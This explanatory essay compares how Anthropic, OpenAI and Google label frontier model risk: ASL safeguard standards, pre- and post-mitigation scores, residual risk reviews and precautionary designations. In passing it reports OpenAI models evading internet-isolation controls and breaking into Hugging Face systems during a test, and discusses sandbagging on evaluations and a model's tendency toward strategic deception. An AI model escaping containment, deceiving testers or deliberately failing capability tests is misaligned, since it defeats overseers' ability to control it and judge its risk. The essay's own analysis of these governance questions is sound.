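Anthropic has changed the requirements for "ASL-3" several times, although the name suggests a fixed set. In version 1.0, ASL-3 security was supposed to ensure that even states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". By May 2025, the standard no longer covered state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. The first version also had concrete rules, such as keeping the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and Anthropic expected expert attackers to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. In October 2024, it replaced much of this detail with descriptions of the result it wanted.

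In the same update, Anthropic also changed the ASL-2 security standard, dropping its commitment to protect against distillation, which means training a copycat model on the original's answers. It reasoned that models under ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection.

In version 3.4, the ASL-3 protections include classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, and bug bounties for finding jailbreaks. They also include "a number of noteworthy security controls", which the policy's summary doesn't name. Anthropic warns that the "specifics may change" but promises to keep the measures at least as robust and to report updates in its regular Risk Reports.

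Protections can also improve without a change of label. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of having the system match or exceed the combined abilities of all the bounty participants. If so, Anthropic can now find weaknesses it would previously have missed in its protections, which are still labelled ASL-3.

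Some change is unavoidable, because a list of defenses from 2023 would be little use against the jailbreaks of 2026. But Anthropic's solution weakened one of the best arguments for safeguard labels, which is that outsiders can check specific measures, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 30 days. Deciding whether attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently takes judgment. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment from a Safeguards Report that the company had compiled itself. The company had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic also planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures, not of whether the safeguards worked.

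Adding a version number to the label would let readers know what the requirements were. "ASL-3 under version 2.2" refers to a particular text with particular exclusions, much as a citation of a building code by its year does. The version number would not show how well the company had met the requirements.

### When meeting the standard isn't enough

People who agree that Anthropic meets ASL-3 can still disagree about whether ASL-3 is enough. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency bribes an engineer who works with the weights and gets a copy of them. Anthropic could still have fully met the security standard, because the standard does not require protection against either the agency or the engineer. The theft may be tolerable if the model's only dangerous ability is helping novices, since the agency has its own experts, but it could be a disaster if the model can replace some of the world's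 leading weapons specialists. The standard is the same in both cases, so judging whether it is sufficient also requires knowing what the model can do.

Anthropic could keep its promises about safeguards and still fall short of what it believes the danger calls for. For models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, it thinks adequate security across the industry would probably mean something close to RAND's level 4, meant to stop thieves with the resources of a state. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but not to level 4. It publishes the plan and the industry-wide recommendations side by side, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

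### From lists to arguments

Anthropic gave up on defining higher levels even though it counts ASL-3 as a success. In February 2026, it wrote that the standard had pushed it to develop better classifiers and had been feasible at a reasonable cost. It had left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping that the right protections would become clearer as models improved. Instead, it came to think that some of the protections might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cites RAND's view that RAND's highest security level, designed to stop the most capable attackers in the world, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

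Anthropic could have kept the labels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. That was to its credit, but any company that writes its own standards has the same option. Such a company can reach a higher level by improving its protections or by weakening the standard, and its announcement would look the same either way.

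In the current version, Anthropic recommends that developers make an argument instead of following a list. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. Anthropic suggests this will probably require safeguards including restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft. A developer with a better method could argue for that instead.

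This approach directly addresses whether the protections are sufficient, which a checklist can't do, but it makes companies harder to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Williams and Freund, whose post gives their own views and not GovAI's, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections but weakened its commitment to stronger ones in the future, especially security against theft by states. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it won't follow.

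Williams and Freund also describe a problem that Anthropic itself had raised with the old scheme. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Separating the finding from a fixed package of protections should reduce that incentive, but it also means that announcing a finding commits the company to less. Williams and Freund's main remaining worry is that outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's own reports, which they compare to "grading its own homework".

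The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, so he pays less attention than usual to its exact wording. That seems a sensible way to read the policy, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to use a safeguard label as a checklist, because a checklist depends on exact wording.

Anthropic still uses the term "ASL". In the appendix on ASLs, it cites its first Risk Report, from February 2026, as an example of using the levels to distinguish current protections. When Anthropic reports on abilities, it refers to thresholds. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic states that it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain".

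Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses claims about both abilities and safeguards to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company's measures would probably mitigate the harm from certain kinds of misalignment, and the report supports this with a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models. A reader who doubts the monitoring can reject that claim and still accept the one about covert capabilities, which would be hard if the report gave only a single level.

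## The view that a label should describe a deployment

The harm a model does depends on its abilities and safeguards, but also on how many people can use it, who they are and what they can connect it to. A label that covered all of this would describe a deployment, meaning a particular model offered to particular people with particular protections, and would report its residual risk. None of the three companies labels its models this way today, though OpenAI came close in 2023 and all three now assess residual risk somewhere in their procedures.

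### Why the same model can carry different risks

Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a company offers it to 100 million people through a public chat service. Each year one user in ten million, or ten people, would try to use it for an attack. The service's filters stop 95% of them, so on average one person gets help every two years.

The company also offers the model to 1,000 vetted researchers, with the biology filters off. Attackers have a good reason to apply for this version. Suppose that even after vetting, they are a hundred times as common among the researchers as among the public, or one in 100,000. On average, 0.01 people a year then get dangerous help. The researchers' version has the same abilities as the public version and much weaker filters, but a fiftieth of the risk.

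These figures are invented, and careless vetting could reverse the result. If one researcher in 2,000 were a would-be attacker, the two versions would be equally risky. A capability label would be identical for both versions, and a label based on filters would make the researchers' version look worse, so the company's board couldn't tell from either label which version to worry about.

### OpenAI's scores before and after safeguards

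The clearest historical example is the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted that December. It covered four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to give a model two scores in each category, both on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

The pre-mitigation score described the model without protections. Testers would look for the "worst known case", which included retraining the model for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests on a version with its safeguards. A regularly updated Scorecard would show both scores.

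OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below, with an exception for work that made the model safer. If the pre-mitigation score reached high, OpenAI had to harden its defenses against theft however well the filters worked, for example by limiting access to a short list of named people.

OpenAI described post-mitigation risk as the "net output" of developing capabilities and safety measures together. It also suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties could be an effective way to lower the score. On that reading, the label describes a deployment, because the same model could be rated high if OpenAI offered it to everyone and medium if only a few hundred trusted people could use it.

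The tests did not fit this idea well. OpenAI defined the levels by what a model could do, such as building valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help. A model scores the same on such a test whether a hundred people or a hundred million can use it. Rerunning the test could show the effect of training the model to refuse, but OpenAI would have had to use judgment to adjust the result for restricted access.

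A model with a passing score could still do harm. A model rated medium for cybersecurity could more than double the productivity of people carrying out key parts of an attack, and one rated medium for weapons could meaningfully help existing experts make a known threat. OpenAI had decided to accept that much risk, using thresholds it called speculative.

### What version 2 replaced

In February 2025, OpenAI was still defending the two scores. It said the first helped it understand how bad a threat could get, and the second let it verify before release that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It dropped the second score in April 2025.

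OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the Capabilities Report replaced the Scorecard, while the evidence about protections went into a separate Safeguards Report. To be released, a model at High now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, whereas previously it had to come down to medium on a second test.

OpenAI's main reason was that safety would increasingly depend on "the right real-world safeguards" as models improved. Test questions are a poor way to measure many of these safeguards, because monitoring may take days to connect suspicious accounts, and an identity check can stop people before they ask the model anything.

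Version 2 is better suited to judging whether a release is safe, but outsiders learn less from it. Under the beta framework, they could have seen whether residual risk was low or medium. Under version 2, they can learn that a model is High and that its safeguards are sufficient, but not whether it qualified barely or comfortably.

Version 2 also limits the deployment view. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". A company that waited for a proposed release before assessing such a model would apply those safeguards too late.

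### How Google decides whether a risk is acceptable

Google begins with a capability label and ends with a judgment about a deployment. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, Google alternates between developing safeguards and testing them until it can write a residual risk assessment for the proposed release. It considers how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, how likely people are to attempt misuse, what would happen if the safeguards failed, and whether the model might become more capable after the assessment.

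The size of the release also matters, since a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. The record of past incidents matters too, because the safeguards have to be stronger if people have often tried to misuse models at this level.

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google adds a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" showing how it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The appropriate governance function then decides whether to accept the risk. It approves the deployment mitigations if the release would not increase the likelihood of harm by more than an acceptable amount. Security is a separate condition, which Google can meet by reaching the recommended level or by judging that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

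Google sometimes judges risk from the deployment alone. It can give a model to a small number of trusted testers without first assessing the model's critical capabilities, provided it considers the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a critical capability level. That judgment depends on who the testers are and how few there are.

The kind of risk determines which deployments need this review.

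| Level the model has reached | Release outside Google | High-risk internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as weapons or cyberattacks | Review of residual risk | No review required | No review required |
| AI research, or stealth and situational awareness | Review of residual risk | Review of residual risk | No review required |

Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model to build a weapon. Those measures protect much less against a model that undermines oversight while helping to build its successor, so for that risk Google reviews high-risk internal uses too. It also considers the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), because a model can cause this kind of harm without a malicious user.

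The last column is the weak point. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A test like that counts as development, so Google's residual risk reviews would not have covered it, although other company rules might have.

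### Whether a rival's model should count

Google also considers what other companies already offer. If another developer's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk, because an attacker Google turned away could use the other model.

Judging a release by the risk it adds is sound for one release, but it fails when every company does it. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. If any single company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can correctly say that it adds no risk, even though the three together account for all of it. A label based on added risk would also improve whenever a competitor acted carelessly.

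Anthropic instead estimates the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution to the total is small. It can still use what competitors do to support its decisions, but if it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and protections with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

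If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the assessment along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This makes it harder for one company to rely on the argument quietly, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three companies.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The absolute estimates appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports, where the company applies the idea of residual risk to itself as a whole. Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses its "models and actions" as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, along with internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that does large-scale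 research with full autonomy.

For each threat, Anthropic sets out the evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, the protections in place on the coverage date, and how well those protections work. It then estimates the remaining risk and separately explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Google combines these two questions when it decides what is "acceptable", trying to balance safety with innovation. Keeping them separate is more useful to outsiders, who might accept Anthropic's estimate of a risk and still think the company should not take it.

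A Risk Report has to stay useful for months while the company keeps changing. Anthropic commits either to follow the practices the report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also discuss whether its decisions to deploy models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

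The reports are less helpful for comparing two products. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together to avoid repetition, as long as it can justify the grouping. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights but different filters and users, so a combined estimate could hide the difference that a deployment label should show.

In most cases, Anthropic also makes the estimates itself. It is working toward regular outside reviews, but it requires one only if the Trust asks, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers then see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could raise concerns if the public version were misleading.

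### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The reviews look for different things because the dangers change. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and before allowing this use it tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor. It also applies the same filters against cyberattacks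 and biological weapons that the public version will have.

A public release brings in many more users, some of whom will try to cause harm. OpenAI then adds investigations after the fact, which can connect suspicious behavior across several accounts. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Its programs for vetted cybersecurity and life science users add protection by letting it offer stronger abilities to defenders and researchers without making them available to everyone.

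A model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than it will ever be in a product, because it may not have finished its safety training and researchers may use it on a much larger scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it put to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe fluids. A deployment label for the public chat service would not describe that use. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote with regulators in mind, has a similar gap. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

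OpenAI is also working toward safety cases for training. In September, it called them "an aspirational north star" and wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It doubted that these safety cases could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complicated behavior emerges at each level of ability.

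The September proposal and Google's framework therefore use "safety case" for arguments about different activities. OpenAI's safety case has to show that it is safe to continue training a model. Google's has to show that Google has sufficiently reduced the severe risks of a model at a Critical Capability Level, and Google uses it to decide on external releases and certain internal uses. A good argument for training a model in a sealed-off environment would not justify releasing the same model to the public.

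### Stolen weights and outdated grades

A grade that counts safeguards can leave out most of the danger if it considers only a model's own users and ignores theft, because the safeguards don't work on a stolen copy. Suppose that, for the invented company with two versions of its model, there is a 1% chance each year that thieves publish the weights, which would give all ten would-be attackers an unfiltered copy. That adds 0.1 to the expected number of attackers who get help, ten times as much as the researchers' version adds through its own users.

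The company faces the risk of theft for as long as it keeps the model's weights, even if it cancels both products, so the risk isn't really specific to either version. Adding up separate grades for the two would count it twice. OpenAI's beta framework avoided this problem by tying security to the model's score before safeguards, and Google does much the same by recommending a security level for each capability level. An assessment of residual risk can therefore supplement a capability finding but can't replace it.

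Deployment grades, like approvals, also go out of date when the company changes the product or opens it to many more people. Google may update its assessments after release as it learns from monitoring and incidents. Any material change to a safety case also goes back to its governance function, but this works only if someone notices that the change is material.

The hardest problem is measuring the safeguards. If the public filters stopped 80% of attackers instead of 95%, the expected number who got help would rise from 0.5 to 2, so an error of 15 percentage points would quadruple the risk. To get the figure right, a company has to predict how determined people will behave over many months from tests by a much smaller group over a much shorter time.

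Tests can miss problems with the model's own behavior too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. The company then used those failures to design new tests. This counts against any grade assigned before anyone has used the model, but it also supports deploying in stages, because a small deployment exposed the problem before a large one could.

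### Dates, conditions and a second result

Supporters of deployment labels can answer much of this by narrowing the labels' scope. A useful statement might be: "On October 1, for the public chat service, with biology filters on and customer retraining off, we judge the remaining risk to be low." It would also list changes that would cancel it, such as a new tool or a jailbreak that works reliably. Anthropic's coverage dates and Google's reviews of a proposed deployment each provide part of such a statement. The statement would be no more reliable than the safeguard tests behind it, but people would know when to stop relying on it.

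The answer to the problem of theft is to publish the capability finding and the residual risk side by side, as OpenAI intended to do with its Scorecard. Its current system cards partly keep this structure. The GPT-6.2 card has separate parts on capabilities, safeguards and internal deployment. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it also described the stronger safeguards that this required.

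These publications put a one-word capability label next to a long description of the protections. A second label, for residual risk, would make them easier to read, but the companies have no common scale for it. OpenAI asks whether it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk and Google asks whether the risk is "acceptable", while Anthropic explains its view in a report. A risk that Google accepts may therefore not be as small as one that OpenAI considers sufficiently minimized.

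In its proposals for US policy, OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety regulation that is "capability-based". There is a practical case for starting with capabilities, even if residual risk is what ultimately matters. Regulators can use capability tests to identify which models need attention before a company has decided who will get them, but no one can estimate residual risk until there is a deployment to assess.

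## Whether a label reports a finding or a failure to rule one out

Regulation based on capability tests needs conclusive results, but tests of the strongest models are often inconclusive. A model may score too well for its developer to argue that it is harmless, but not well enough to show that it is dangerous. The developer still has to decide how to protect it before release. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released models with the protections required for a capability threshold without having found that the models reached it. This is known as a precautionary designation. Someone who sees only the label can't distinguish such a model from one that the company knows to be dangerous.

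### Four states

When a developer compares a model with a capability threshold, it can end up in one of four states.

| State | What the developer concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has the ability | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity |
| Not ruled out | The model may have the ability, and the evidence doesn't settle it | Claude Opus 4, help with known weapons |
| Near | The model has passed a warning mark below the threshold | Gemini 3 Pro, cyberattacks |
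| Ruled out | The model lacks the ability | Claude Sonnet 4, help with known weapons |

"Not ruled out" describes the evidence about a model, though it is easy to misread as a middling level of ability. Two models with identical abilities could get different labels because one developer ran better tests.

The "near" state can overlap with the others. Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before Google next assesses the risk. If a model passes one, Google studies it more closely, and may then conclude that the model is below the CCL or may be unable to tell. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) formally calls the second outcome "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and protects a model with this status accordingly.

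### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided how to protect Claude Opus 4 before it knew how dangerous the model was. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved on some biology tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they might be required and expected to need practice running them.

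When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 and could not rule it out. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. The system card for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gives the results behind these conclusions. Four of those results show that the evidence was above some of Anthropic's thresholds and below others.

| Test | Marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
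|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

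In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, though every participant made critical errors. The result for Opus 4 was below the 2.8 mark, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which was sensible given such small groups.

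Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task and fell between the marks on the other. Sonnet 4 fell between them on both. Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation in that case, but Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The deciding evidence seems to have come from Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who spent three days trying to get help from the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but did not think Sonnet 4's improvements were large enough to increase harm. Both "ruled out" and "not ruled out" were therefore judgments about all the evidence.

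The evidence against ASL-4 was weaker and came from fewer tests, although ruling it out was the firmest statement in the announcement. One expert questioned the models for two days about designing new biological weapons, and found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7. The new models scored clearly below the lower mark on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic also used a set of questions about unusual biology, but didn't treat the results as strong evidence, and the set had no clear pass mark. The models were probably far enough below the higher threshold for this evidence to be adequate.

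Anthropic called the designation provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 protections if further study showed those were enough. In February 2026, it reported that it had been improving its ASL-3 protections since activating them.

### What OpenAI means by "treated as High"

OpenAI expresses the same uncertainty with the verb "treat". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' tests, records that GPT-5 "is treated as" High in the biological and chemical category. OpenAI was still using a precautionary designation in that category for Astra in September 2026.

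Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first coding model that OpenAI treated as High in that area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* had described its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the newer model reaches the threshold but can't rule it out. OpenAI activated the safeguards that go with High anyway. The same document reports that the model does not reach High in self-improvement, so one model had both precautionary designations and a firmer negative result.

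In a few months, scores on capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. TechInformed reported that OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That assumption is weaker than a conclusion that a particular model has reached High.

An outside test of GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the evidence was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model was strong at well-defined tasks, such as spotting misconfigured systems, but weak at long-term planning and reasoning about how to avoid detection. The model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, one of the tests Irregular used.

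Irregular describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that early warning scores may trigger. This fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the Preparedness Framework defines High as a level of ability. Irregular's description treats it as something the company does, much like an ASL.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overstated the company's evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), he posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence of this. People who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had found the capability.

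### Google's alert thresholds

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, passed an alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Google gave it 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, each a single step in an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model solved 11, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The model solved two of the 11 by finding an unintended shortcut. Google's experts still counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them the intended way.

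That put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google had expected this test to become too easy for models and had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. To complete one, a model might need to scout a network, exploit a flaw, explore further and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, so Google concluded that it was below the CCL. Google still kept protections in place as a precaution.

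The harder test made it possible to rule out the CCL again, but a score of zero out of 13 could hide a lot of progress, because a model that failed only at the last stage would score the same as one that failed at the first. Google called the results preliminary. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the alert threshold but below the CCL, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes AI companies' policies.

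Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but later analysis confirmed that the model had not reached it.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, although it did at least as well as its predecessors on most of Google's biology and chemistry tests. This is partly because Google had changed its method in September 2025. It now assesses more directly the additional harm a model might cause in the real world, and considers the new alert threshold better calibrated to that harm. Deep Think's alert and Gemini 3 Pro's lack of one are therefore results on different scales. Google continued to apply CBRN protections to Gemini 3 Pro anyway.

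Google reportedly could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk separately against the CCL and the lower Tracked Capability Level. It also describes tests of the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, covering both their scope and their resistance to attack, but no such tests for manipulation. The safeguards and tests are consistent with the reported status but can't establish it, because Google also protected Gemini 3 Pro in both areas when that model was below both CCLs.

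### Why ruling out gets harder

Test questions are good at identifying weak models. A model that can't answer basic questions about handling viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one. A high score is much harder to interpret, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Their analysis for the research group Epoch AI covers eight developers. Public question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had outperformed human experts on most such sets.

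Some of these tests are also only loosely connected to the danger. In one common test, the model has to find errors that testers have inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but Ho and Berg note that a real attacker could look up the correct version. They prefer SecureBio's virology test, which covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. But Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on that test, and Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model, so it could learn little from Opus 4 passing the same test.

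In February 2026, Anthropic said its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. This left it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to make a strong argument that it was high.

Better evidence comes from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. The most realistic ones take place in a laboratory, because a written plan doesn't show whether a novice has the manual skill to carry it out. Laboratory studies are slow, however. Anthropic supported a large one but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

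Google had the same difficulty with Gemini 3 Pro. It considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The trial had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results were only indirect evidence about the newer model.

Ho and Berg suggest running such studies regularly, for example every six months. They warn that a study could still overstate the danger if it gives participants a working laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it if an attacker would keep trying for much longer than the participants did. Six months is also a long time at the current pace of releases, since OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and two successors in November.

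Sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose, is a particular problem when a developer tries to rule out a capability, because that conclusion depends on the model failing. It could lead the developer to remove protections the model needs. OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch sandbagging in Astra, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the problem within its CBRN assessment.

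Gemini 3 Pro solved only 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 that tested whether it understood its own situation. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in limited circumstances, but Google thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth. This argument was reasonable for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models improve, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities could fail the stealth tests on purpose.

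### When precaution is worth the cost

A calculation shows why a company might protect a model that probably isn't dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that releasing it unprotected would cause 100 units of harm if it does. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm, but they have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units of harm, whether or not the model needs them. The expected harm is therefore 20 units without safeguards and 5 with them.

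- Expected cost without safeguards: 0.20 × 100 = 20
- Cost with safeguards: 5

The safeguards are worth applying even though the model has an 80% chance of being harmless. The two costs are equal when the chance of the ability is 5%, since 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the chance is any higher, the company should apply the safeguards. Applying them therefore doesn't mean the company thinks the model is likely to be dangerous.

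Real safeguards are imperfect. If they prevented only 80% of the harm, the expected cost with safeguards would be 5 + 0.20 × 20 = 9, still well below the 20 expected without them. The break-even chance would rise to 6.25%.

The cost of the safeguards matters more. If perfect safeguards cost 30 units, they would be worthwhile only above a 30% chance, and the same company would release the model without them. Two companies could therefore agree about a model's abilities and still treat it differently because one has cheaper filters. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 4 to add only moderate computing costs and to block legitimate requests by mistake in only a narrow range of conversations.

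The example leaves out the effects of delay. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. A company that can't release a model until it has the answer may have to wait months, while a competitor may not. If the company applies precautionary protections, it can release the model and continue testing.

### What precaution can hide

Ho and Berg were skeptical of the tests behind Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4. They concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought the decision was largely justified, because the tests could not exclude the danger either. The calculation supports their judgment, as long as the chance of danger wasn't tiny and the protections cost as little as Anthropic expected.

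The main argument against precaution is that once a company has cheap safeguards, it has little financial reason to find out whether the model is dangerous. In the example, a perfect test would let the company pay for safeguards only if the model needed them, which would reduce the expected cost from 5 units to 0.20 × 5 = 1. The company should therefore pay at most 4 units for the test, and a large laboratory trial could easily cost more than that.

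Other people may need the answer much more. Suppose a government is considering an industry-wide rule that would cost 40 units and prevent the same 100 units of harm. It should act only if the chance of that harm is above 40%. The company's 20% justifies its own filters but not the rule, and knowing that the company has applied the filters doesn't help the government much.

When Anthropic created its policy, it hoped that once a model reached a threshold, it could take its evidence to governments and other companies and ask them to act too. In February 2026, it admitted that this had largely not worked. It had protected its own models as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry.

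The uncertainty also makes it harder to hold a company to its promises. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was confused about the difference between a model that reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and asked whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. That is a fair question about any promise that takes effect when a model reaches a threshold, because outsiders can't tell when the promise took effect if the company never announces that a model has reached the threshold.

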